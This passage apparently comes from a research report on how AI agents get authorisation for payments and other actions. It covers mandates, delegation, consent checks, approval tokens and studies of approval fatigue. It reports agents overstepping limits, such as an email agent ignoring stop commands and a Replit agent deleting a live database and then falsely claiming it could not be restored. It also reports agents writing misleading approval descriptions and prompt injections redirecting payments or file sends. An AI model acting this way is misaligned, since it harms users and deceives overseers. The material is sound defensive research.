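After a dispute, an investigator can combine AP2's mandates and receipts to show what the user approved and what information each company received. In Stuff, Luitel objects that the protocol doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone retrieves it. AP2 explicitly leaves these matters outside its specification. Fortune republished the article as *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), with a headline that calls the protocol "no help" with unapproved purchases, a stronger claim than Luitel makes.

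AP2 would help with the shirt if the retailer required a mandate. The user never signed one for a purchase, so the retailer should refuse the sale. The protocol is less useful to a user who signed limits that were too loose. If Dana approved a mandate that allowed any payee and the agent paid 9026, every signature would be valid, and the records would support the company that accepted the payment.

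The law may not protect her either. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's summary of the US rules, if a consumer gives an agent credentials for paying from a bank account, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even those that exceed what the consumer intended. The credit card rules treat a charge as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which arguably includes an agent that oversteps. A record proving that Dana meant something narrower would be useful evidence, but it might not get her money back.

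Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn the user's request into limits, have the user approve them, and sign the result. Every call would then include a reference number for the task, which would also appear in every company's records. The number would only link the records. Permission would still have to come from the signed limits, which the retailer would check before completing the sale. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but Luitel notes that it doesn't expressly require evidence connecting one company's records to another's.

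### Passing authority to another agent

Suppose Dana's agent finds the account number and hands the payment to a second agent that specialises in transfers. The second agent should receive no more authority than the first one had. If *A*₀ is the set of actions Dana authorised, *A*₁ the set her agent may take and *A*₂ the set it passes on, the rule is

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

Under this rule, any agent in the chain may remove permissions, because that gives nobody new power. Adding one requires Dana's approval.

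The proposals differ in who enforces the rule. Under Nelson's draft, the first agent signs a sub-receipt that refers to Dana's receipt, and the verifier rejects the sub-receipt if its scope exceeds that of Dana's. With token exchange, an agent asks the authorisation server for a new token, and the server decides what to put in it. Jones et al. allow the new token to be narrower but let each server's policy decide whether it is. They also warn that if a server doesn't authenticate the programs that request tokens, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

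The bank may also want to know which agents the authority passed through. A token can list them by nesting one actor claim inside another, but under RFC 8693 the earlier actors "remain informational only", according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). This Internet-Draft, whose June version expires on 17 December 2026, proposes six ways to preserve and verify the list.

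Narrowing is safe only if the original limit was right, because an agent that narrows a permission may also be making a choice for the user:

| What Dana authorised | What her agent passes on | Within her limit? | What she asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars to any account | 100 dollars to 4471 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 dollars to any account | 100 dollars to 9026 | Yes | No |
| 100 dollars to the account in the bill | 100 dollars to 4471 | Yes | Yes |
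| 100 dollars to the account in the bill | 100 dollars to 9026 | No | No |

In the second row, the agent narrows its authority as the rule permits, but to the wrong payee. A verifier can catch this only if it receives the permission together with Dana's reference to the bill and trustworthy evidence of what the bill contains.

Comparing each agent's permissions with the original also isn't enough when there are several agents, as Zhou and Zhang's example of the duplicate purchase showed. The limit has to apply to their total. If Dana authorised *n* payments and her agent passes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on to others, then

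*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … ≤ *n*

When an agent delegates a user's spending allowance to two other agents, a signature on each delegation can't keep their combined spending within the limit, because the bank that receives one delegation may never see the other. Either the first agent's trusted code has to divide the allowance between them, or every payment has to go through a service that tracks the total.

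Dana may also change her mind after her authority has been passed on. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the old token doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. Servers can extend the revocation to the new token, but the standard doesn't require them to. In an example from Jones et al., the new token lasts one minute, which limits how long an agent could keep using authority that the user has withdrawn.

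## Why can an approval be given without authorising the action?

When an agent's permissions don't settle whether it may take an action, it can use a consent check, which asks a person, or a model standing in for one, to approve the action before it runs. In a survey that Kodathala and colleagues cite, 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of consent check. Dana could still lose 100 dollars to account 9026, even if she read a question about her bill carefully and answered it honestly. The agent might supply the answer itself, or it might get her approval for one payment and then make another.

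### A test in two parts

Kodathala and colleagues start with logins, where many services ask for a second factor, such as a code from a phone, on top of a password. This helps because the two factors are kept in separate places, so a thief who has the password doesn't have the phone. But if the user types both into the same fake login page, the thief gets both at once and the code adds no protection.

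Companies often describe an approval step as a second factor for agents. Kodathala and colleagues accept that description only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. Controlling the agent includes controlling its tools, the machine it runs on and every channel it can write to. A passkey (a signing key that a device holds for its user) therefore gives no extra protection if it is stored on the agent's machine.

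European payment law already ties a customer's approval to a specific payment. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who pays online must normally authenticate with at least two elements, such as a password and a phone, and a breach of one must not compromise the others. Authentication generates a code that the bank may accept only once. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the code. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on successor laws on 29 October 2026.

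If Dana authenticates a payment of 100 dollars to 4471 under rules like these, nobody can use her code to pay 9026. But as with a Rich Authorization Request, the rules don't protect her if the agent fills in 9026 before she authenticates and she doesn't notice.

Kodathala and colleagues break the test down into seven properties. They use "effect" to mean an operation together with all its arguments.

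| Property | What it requires | What could happen to Dana without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Nothing under the agent's control can read, forge, give or reuse the approval | The agent answers its own question |
| Effect binding | The approval covers one exact action, and only that action runs | She approves 4471 and the agent pays 9026 |
| Single use | An approval expires and runs at most one action | The agent pays the bill twice |
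| Trusted rendering | Code that the agent cannot influence builds the request from the actual call, and different calls never look the same | The request names the company, but the money goes to 9026 |
| Verifiable record | An outsider can confirm that the user's device signed this action | She and the agent's provider disagree about what she approved |
| Limited grants | An approval for later actions covers only what the user accepted, for a set number of uses and a set time | Her grant for payments to 4471 also covers 9026 |
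| Limits on requests | The agent cannot get an approval by asking over and over | She refuses 9026 four times and accepts it the fifth time |

An approval can have all seven properties and still be a mistake, because a person may approve a harmful action that the request describes accurately.

### What weak consent checks lack

Many consent checks fail the test in ways that are easy to overlook, because the user does see a question or does say yes:

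| Consent check | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| An instruction to "confirm before acting" | Code that enforces it |
| A `confirmed` flag in the call | Independence, because the agent sets the flag |
| A yes in a chat that the agent can write to | Independence, because someone else may have answered |
| A request in the agent's own words | Trusted rendering |
| Approval of a tool or a session | Effect binding and single use |
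| A standing grant, such as "always allow" | Often, limits on which later actions it covers |

Summer Yue, who directs research on alignment and safety at the technology company Meta, relied on the first of these in February 2026. She had connected the agent program OpenClaw to her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to compact the agent's text, replacing older parts with something shorter, and her instruction was lost. The agent began to delete her email. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing and telling it to stop in each of the next three minutes, while it kept running commands. She had to run to her computer to stop it.

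Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". It was easy to make because the small inbox could not have revealed the problem. Yan (2026) concludes from the incident, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Yue's instruction was part of the text that the model read, and no code between the model and the mailbox had a record of it. If a mediator had refused every deletion that lacked an approval, losing the instruction would have made no difference.

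UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe another case like Yue's, on the programming platform Replit in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told an agent to make no changes, but it erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The same credential opened both the test database and the live one, so the only barrier was the wording of the instruction.

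A developer might respond by building the confirmation into the tool, so that a payment runs only if the call includes it:

```
pay(amount = 100, payee = "account 9026", confirmed = true)
```

The code now enforces a check, but the model writes `true` just as it writes the payee, so the flag records only the agent's claim that Dana agreed. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test policy of their own, which relied on the agent to report whether the user had asked for an action. When the agent falsely reported that the user had asked for a change to the agent's stored memory, the policy allowed the change without requiring anyone's approval.

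A yes in the agent's chat is better evidence, provided that only Dana can give it. Kodathala and colleagues recount cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which testers tried to mislead working agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the owner. Two other agents rightly distrusted an email, but tried to verify it by asking the user of the possibly compromised account to confirm their own identity. All three agents were careful, but they asked through channels where the answer proved nothing.

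Sending the approval request to Dana's phone keeps the agent from answering it, but the agent may still write it. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address and describes the action as sending the report to the boss, which is true but omits the copy. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the action when shown this description, and all refused it when shown the actual list of recipients instead.

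A feature of the Model Context Protocol has the same gap. It lets a server ask the user a question through the agent program, and the software that Kodathala and colleagues tested passed on the server's wording unchanged. In their test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both payments ran after the reply "accept". The protocol's specification directs sensitive questions to a different mode, so a careful developer could avoid this problem. A one-time code is even less informative. Dana may receive it on a separate device, but it is valid for any call the agent makes.

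A genuine approval can also be too broad. If Dana approves "use the payment tool" or "continue this session", her approval covers both payments. Even approving one exact call may not limit the agent to that call, because some programs store the approval and read the arguments again later, by which time they may have changed. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent programs and toolkits. They were able to measure whether eight approval mechanisms limited the agent to the approved call, and found that three passed, one passed partly and four failed.

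#### Approving actions in advance

A standing grant is an approval that also covers later actions. Yan built a system in which users set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. A program between the agent and its tools sorts each tool by consequence, using its name and description, then applies the strictest matching rule. If no rule matches, it asks the user. It doesn't sort calls by their arguments, so "allow spending" would permit the payments to both 4471 and 9026.

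The European payment rules also permit standing grants, but only narrow ones. A bank may skip strong authentication for payees on a customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, as long as the customer authenticated when adding them. It may also skip strong authentication for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. The rule for a series would suit a fixed monthly bill, because an agent could choose only when to pay.

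Whether a grant makes people safer depends partly on how carefully they read the request. In a simulated attack, Kodathala and colleagues had an agent try to extend an approval for status emails to a new recipient. They compared a design that offered narrow grants with one that offered none. Grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% when the simulated approver read the main fields of each request. They raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver sometimes approved without reading, because one unread approval then also covered later emails.

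### An approved command with an unapproved effect

Even when the right person sees the exact command and it runs unchanged, it may do more than that person approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) demonstrates this in Claude Code with ordinary programming tasks and no attacker.

Programmers use a tool called git to save versions of a project. Saving a version is a commit, and it normally includes only the changes that the programmer has selected. A project can also have hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at certain moments. In Wang's example, a developer has approved this command:

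```
git commit -m "wip"
```

The project has a hook that selects every changed file before each commit, which is a common convention. One of those files contains rough notes the developer didn't intend to commit. The agent runs the approved command, which commits the notes along with the other changed files.

This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45%, with a margin of error from about 26% to 66%). In ten other runs the agent tried a narrower command, such as one naming a single file, and Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text. In the last run the agent never tried to commit. Claude Code could therefore distinguish between commands, but the hook was not part of the command.

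#### Outside the grant or beyond it

Wang defines two ways for an approval to fail. Let *G* be the grant, *c* the call that the agent makes and *σ* the state of the machine, including any hooks. *D*(*G*, *c*) is true if the grant admits the call, which requires the right tool and text, the same agent and the same session. *E*(*c*, *σ*) is the set of things that happen when the call runs, and Perm(*G*, *c*) is the set that the grant allows. The approval has failed if the program runs the call without asking again and

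¬*D*(*G*, *c*)  or  *E*(*c*, *σ*) ⊈ Perm(*G*, *c*)

The left-hand condition describes a call outside the grant, and the right-hand condition describes an effect beyond it. The grant allows the commit call, but the notes are in *E* and not in Perm. "Effect" is broader here than when Kodathala and colleagues use the word, because it includes consequences that do not appear in the call.

Suppose Dana approves a payment to 4471. If a second agent uses her approval, its call is outside the grant. If her own agent makes the payment as approved and the bank covers it with an overdraft loan, the call is within the grant but the loan is outside it.

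Deciding what belongs in Perm takes judgement. Wang wrote down what each approval covers but did not ask developers how they would have understood it. A developer who had installed the hook might well expect it to run.

#### What a bound token stopped

Wang then built a token that ties an approval to seven things: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope of the grant and an expiry time. For a grant that covers a pattern of commands, the token can bind only the pattern, since nobody knows the exact command yet. Before each call, a mediator looks for a valid token that matches. Wang replayed the recorded runs through this check:

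| What went wrong | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent used the first agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A rule from an earlier session applied in a later one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The commit included notes that the hook had selected | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An approved test command read a file beyond the grant | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The agent's description omitted the file that a command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

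The token stopped calls outside the grant, such as those from a different agent or session, because they changed one of the recorded fields. It could not stop an approved command from having effects beyond the grant, because the agent, session and command all matched the approval. The only commit it prevented was in a run where the agent had added a harmless status command to the approved text. In a live run with the token check switched on, the mediator correctly admitted the approved commit, and the hook added the notes as before.

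The result for earlier sessions is less solid than it appears in the table. Claude Code doesn't record the session in which a user created a standing rule, so Wang made up an earlier session for the token to reject. Six live runs, three with a second agent and three with a session mismatch, ended in refusals, as expected from the replay. All the runs used the same agent program and model, and they shared background material, including summaries of previous sessions, so the rates may not carry over to other settings. The trial token would also fail the first part of Kodathala and colleagues' test, because Wang stored its secret key in a file the agent could have read, and an agent with the key could make its own tokens.

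#### Predicting what a command will do

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, found the same gap by comparing 111 approval records with what the approved commands did. They sorted effects into six broad classes, including file changes and network access. The explicit text of 40 records omitted at least one class of effect. This number fell to 17 after allowing for general knowledge of what each type of command does, and to 13 after also allowing for details in the project's own files, which anyone could have inspected beforehand.

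They also prove a limit similar to the one on row-level checks. The command `npm run build` might run a local script in one project and download something in another. If the approval record is the same for both, no rule based only on the record can reliably allow the first and refuse the second. The record has to include the script or a prediction of what it will do.

Zhang and colleagues tested such predictions on 17 workflows they had set aside for the purpose. Adding predicted effects to the records cut the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. But with these fuller records, their policy triggered a further approval request in 17 of 18 cases, including nine in which the original record already covered everything the command did. A stricter rule reduced the extra requests to 7 of 18, but it triggered no request in two of the seven cases where an effect was missing.

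### Building an approval that covers the action

To measure what each property contributes, Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up (ASU). Most of its parts come from earlier work, such as an approval design from Microsoft. Suppose Dana's agent has settled on account 9026 and tries to pay it. A mediator on a separate machine, which holds the means to make payments, handles the request as follows:

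1. The mediator rewrites the call in a canonical form, so that the same action always has the same text. It puts the arguments in a fixed order, writes out file paths in full and cuts web addresses down to a few standard parts. It refuses any argument that the tool doesn't define, and accepts at most one amount.
2. It computes a digest of this text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
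3. It consults its policy, which may allow the call, refuse it or require approval. If the policy requires approval, the mediator stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. It builds an approval card from the stored call and displays it on Dana's phone, without passing it through the agent.
5. If Dana agrees, a passkey on her phone signs the digest together with the reference number and a random value. The mediator verifies the signature and keeps it as a record.
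6. When the agent returns with the reference number, the mediator marks the approval as used and executes the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the mediator refuses.

In symbols, with H as the function that computes digests, Dana's phone signs *s*:

*h* = H(canonical call)

*s* = H(*h*, reference number, random value)

The payments to 4471 and 9026 have different digests, so a signature for one is not valid for the other. AP2's signed mandates bind a payment in a similar way. Executing the stored call matters as much as the signature, because it leaves no second set of arguments for anyone to alter.

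The card might look like this:

```
PAY 100.00 dollars to "account 9026"
Note: first payment to this account

Explanation from the agent (untrusted, may be false):
  Paying the company's bill.
```

ASU lists every recipient or account in the title, so that none can be hidden in a minor field. It makes invisible characters visible, collapses long stretches of blank space, and separates argument names the agent chose from ASU's own labels. The agent's explanation stays hidden until the user opens it.

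The question on the card isn't misleading, but Dana may be unable to answer it because 9026 may mean nothing to her. ASU displays who the agent reports started the action, with a warning that nobody has verified this. She needs to know that the number came from an email and not from the bill, which a mediator that tracked sources could show her.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that an action runs only if the user approved that action. The proof assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the device that signs, and that the page on the phone shows the card that matches the signature. The last assumption is needed because a passkey signs a value without displaying it. When they dropped any one of the three assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

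Circumstances can also change between the approval and the action. According to UT Austin's slides, "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." In their example, a teacher approves a make-up quiz for one student. The approval lasts 15 minutes and records that the student has made no attempt and that the quiz is unpublished. The system checks both facts again just before it acts, and if either has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. For Dana, a useful condition to check would be that the bill is still unpaid. The slides also warn against treating an unavailable approver as one who has agreed.

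Such a check would help only a little with Wang's commit. If the approval recorded the project's hooks, the system could detect whether a hook had changed since the developer gave approval, but the check would not show what an unchanged hook was about to do.

### What the trusted card changed

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU against scripted attacks and compared it with weaker designs. When an approval named no particular action, attacks that replaced the arguments afterwards, used the approval twice or extended it to a new recipient succeeded every time. None succeeded against ASU when a simulated approver read the main fields of the card.

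Binding doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. In tests based on AgentDojo, the agent described the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. When a simulated approver compared the request with the task, 54% of attacks succeeded if the request was in the agent's own words. With ASU's card, 3% succeeded, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval. But when the simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, the card didn't help, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

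Some agent programs already send approval requests to a model instead of a person, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models from nine companies in that role. Each model received the user's request and an approval request for one action. There were 23 attacks and 11 harmless near misses, such as a large payment that the user had asked for. Across all the models, the results were:

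| | Agent's description | Trusted card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

Every model improved. Some attacks were impossible to catch from the description because it left out the only thing that was wrong. Once these models had the card, removing the agent's explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

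The models' 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably an overestimate. Kodathala and colleagues filled messages with placeholder text such as "report placeholder" to avoid using real content. The card displayed this text, but the description did not. The models cited the placeholder as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%, although a card that reveals more still gives an approver more to object to.

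The models did worst on the card when the attack replaced a value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. They refused 88% of these attacks. Dana's bill would be harder because her request doesn't contain the account number. A model would need to see the bill, as well as her request and the card, to check 9026.

#### The second device and repeated requests

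Putting the card on a separate phone made no measurable difference. When Kodathala and colleagues tried the same card on the agent's own machine, the results matched in 137 of 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks and in every comparison based on AgentDojo. The other three differed only because the same-machine version offered no standing grants. This was expected because none of the attacks took over the machine's display. The phone would matter if an attacker could do that, and it also produces the signature that lets an outsider verify the approval later.

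An agent could still get a harmful request approved by asking repeatedly. In one attack, the agent made up to 30 harmful requests in a session, and without limits on requests, at least one was always approved. ASU's standard settings allow one open request per session and six calls a minute, and they lock the agent out after three refusals. With limits in place, the attack still succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials. Limits reduce the number of requests that reach the approver, but the approver can still mistakenly approve one of them.

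Kodathala and colleagues used no human approvers. They assumed the rates at which simulated approvers missed details, such as a 20% chance of overlooking a change in the first part of an email address. The figures for repeated requests depend on those assumptions, and the tests with language models don't show how often a person would read the card.

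## Do people stop unauthorised actions when they are asked?

Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers, but other researchers have measured how real people respond to approval requests. People approve a large share of the requests they should refuse, and that share depends heavily on what the screen shows and how many requests they have already seen.

### When every step looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one vendor contains text phrased as instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A person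 who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the agent put the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself. Dana's payment to 9026 is cumulative because the number looks wrong only to someone who compares it with the bill.

Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and displays the exact pending call, with the file's history beside it. Directly above the buttons is a single statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. The facts come from a monitor that tracks the file's lineage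 without using the agent's own account.

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
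| Conventional prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | The description and the arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The call, the restriction and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts. The conventional prompt and the exact call left out the restriction, so many of the unsafe approvals on those screens reflect missing information more than carelessness. Comparing the log with the ledger isolates the effect of how the facts are arranged, and the evidence for that effect is weaker. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have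 made no difference. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

Even with the ledger, people approved about a quarter of the requests that broke the restriction. Half of the requests they saw were bad, which gave them an advantage that users rarely have. Someone who sees one bad request in a thousand will probably check less carefully.

The participants always saw correct statements about consequences, but a real monitor can make mistakes. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block both violations and uncertain cases, with no person involved. With one small open model, this reduced runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 of 120 to 100.

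The gate needs complete records and the user's own restriction. When some of the records were missing, the monitor found only 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking uncertain cases cut legitimate completions to 77%. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the restriction, the monitor found 38% and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for the user's stated restriction. They suggest letting the gate settle clear cases and asking people about the uncertain ones, telling them what evidence is missing.

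### Deciding in advance

People who make mistakes when asked to approve actions might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent handled their inbox, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond the tasks on the agent's own initiative, with no attacker involved.

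One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rules gave the weakest protection. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, compared with about 40% under the rules, an adjusted difference of 20.1 percentage points (interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also blocked less than the model's review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably reduce the total time people spent, including setup.

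The rules people chose explain this. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postpones the decision. Those rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them when asked. "Allow" rules let through another 15, so 148 overreaching actions ran in total.

| Overreaching action | Approved, judging every action | Approved, after the model's review | Approved, under "ask" rules |
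|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

These approval rates don't prove that writing rules makes people more lenient. Anyone who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the last column leaves out some of the strictest participants. The overall difference in blocking avoids this problem because it counts the actions that "never" rules stopped.

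The middle column shows a limit of automatic review. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, which is the most a detector can do, but they still approved 46% of them.

Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". For example, both actions that read private data went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule for private information would have stopped them without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule. The others kept the choice open, which was reasonable because they were writing a general rule without knowing what it would cover. Participants also reported feeling about equally in control under all three designs, so that feeling is a poor measure of protection.

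Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because each prompt described its action accurately and users are entitled to add to their own request. Somebody who reads "buy a 25-dollar lounge pass" and agrees may want one. The approvals in the invoice study are harder to defend, because they contradict a restriction that was still in force. Yan's results still show that asking users for approval doesn't keep an agent within the original request, since people often accept whatever the agent suggests next.

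### Approving out of habit

Outside an experiment, nearly all requests are routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A careful user would also approve most routine commands, so neither figure proves carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when a request seems worth reading, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

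Anthropic then tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and at one point in each session it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These rates may be too low, because the testers were working in a prepared environment and had less to lose than people working on their own machines. It is harder to explain the decline over a session this way. Researchers call it approval fatigue, which means that people who repeatedly answer the same kind of question stop reading it.

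Software practitioners describe the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Some 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The 47.7% seems too high, given the result with the testers. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who reads them carefully called the work "exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

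Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, which matters for systems that learn from past answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the decisions of 205 participants to build a model that predicts whether a user will let an agent share a piece of data. Its predictions matched the user's own choice 85.1% of the time. But the participants often granted too much or too little, and a model that learns from reflexive approvals will presumably learn to approve.

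Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused access to files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. One such prompt read `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. People write public reports when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. But they do show how review fails when prompts are frequent and give little information, because users stop reading them or turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

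### Asking less often

Standing grants reduce the number of prompts, so users can give each one more attention. But a typical "always allow" button covers anything the same tool can do, so a user who clicks it for a file search in a sales folder also approves searches of the whole home directory.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that draws a narrower boundary. It sits between the agent and its MCP tools and describes each call by four properties: where its input comes from, where its output goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. If *φ* describes the new call and *φ*′ a boundary that the user has already approved, the rule is

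allow without asking only if *φ* ⊑ *φ*′

where ⊑ means that the call stays within the boundary on all four properties. A boundary can also name particular resources. When the agent asks to search the sales folder, the user can allow that one search, all searches in the folder, or something wider. If the user picks the folder, later searches there need no prompt, but a search of the home directory does, and so does a deletion inside the folder. Users can add absolute rules as well, such as never sending project files to outsiders, and no later approval overrides them.

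If Dana had approved payments to account 4471 in this way, the payment to 9026 would fall outside that approval and ConLeash would prompt her again, though whether she refused would depend on her reading the prompt.

In a May 2026 study with 16 people, three said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to dismiss them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. This rise is not necessarily a bad sign, because each lasting permission had a limit. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of tool calls go ahead without a prompt. The sample is small, and these figures don't measure how well people judged the prompts that remained.

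A language model describes each call before fixed rules compare it with the boundary, so ConLeash is only as reliable as those descriptions.

### Handing the review to a model

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent take most actions without asking the user. It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A language model classifier allows or blocks shell commands, web requests and most other calls.

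According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain an attacker's text. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about what was flagged. The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, with some exceptions, and define anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

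Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out tool results has a drawback. If a user never named a particular job on a server, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. A reviewer like this would receive Dana's request, the calls that opened the bill and searched the mailbox, and the payment to 9026. It wouldn't receive either of the texts that contain an account number, so it could refuse both candidate payments or allow both, but it would have no basis for treating them differently.

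Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |
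| The dangerous commands from the study of testers | Missed 11% |

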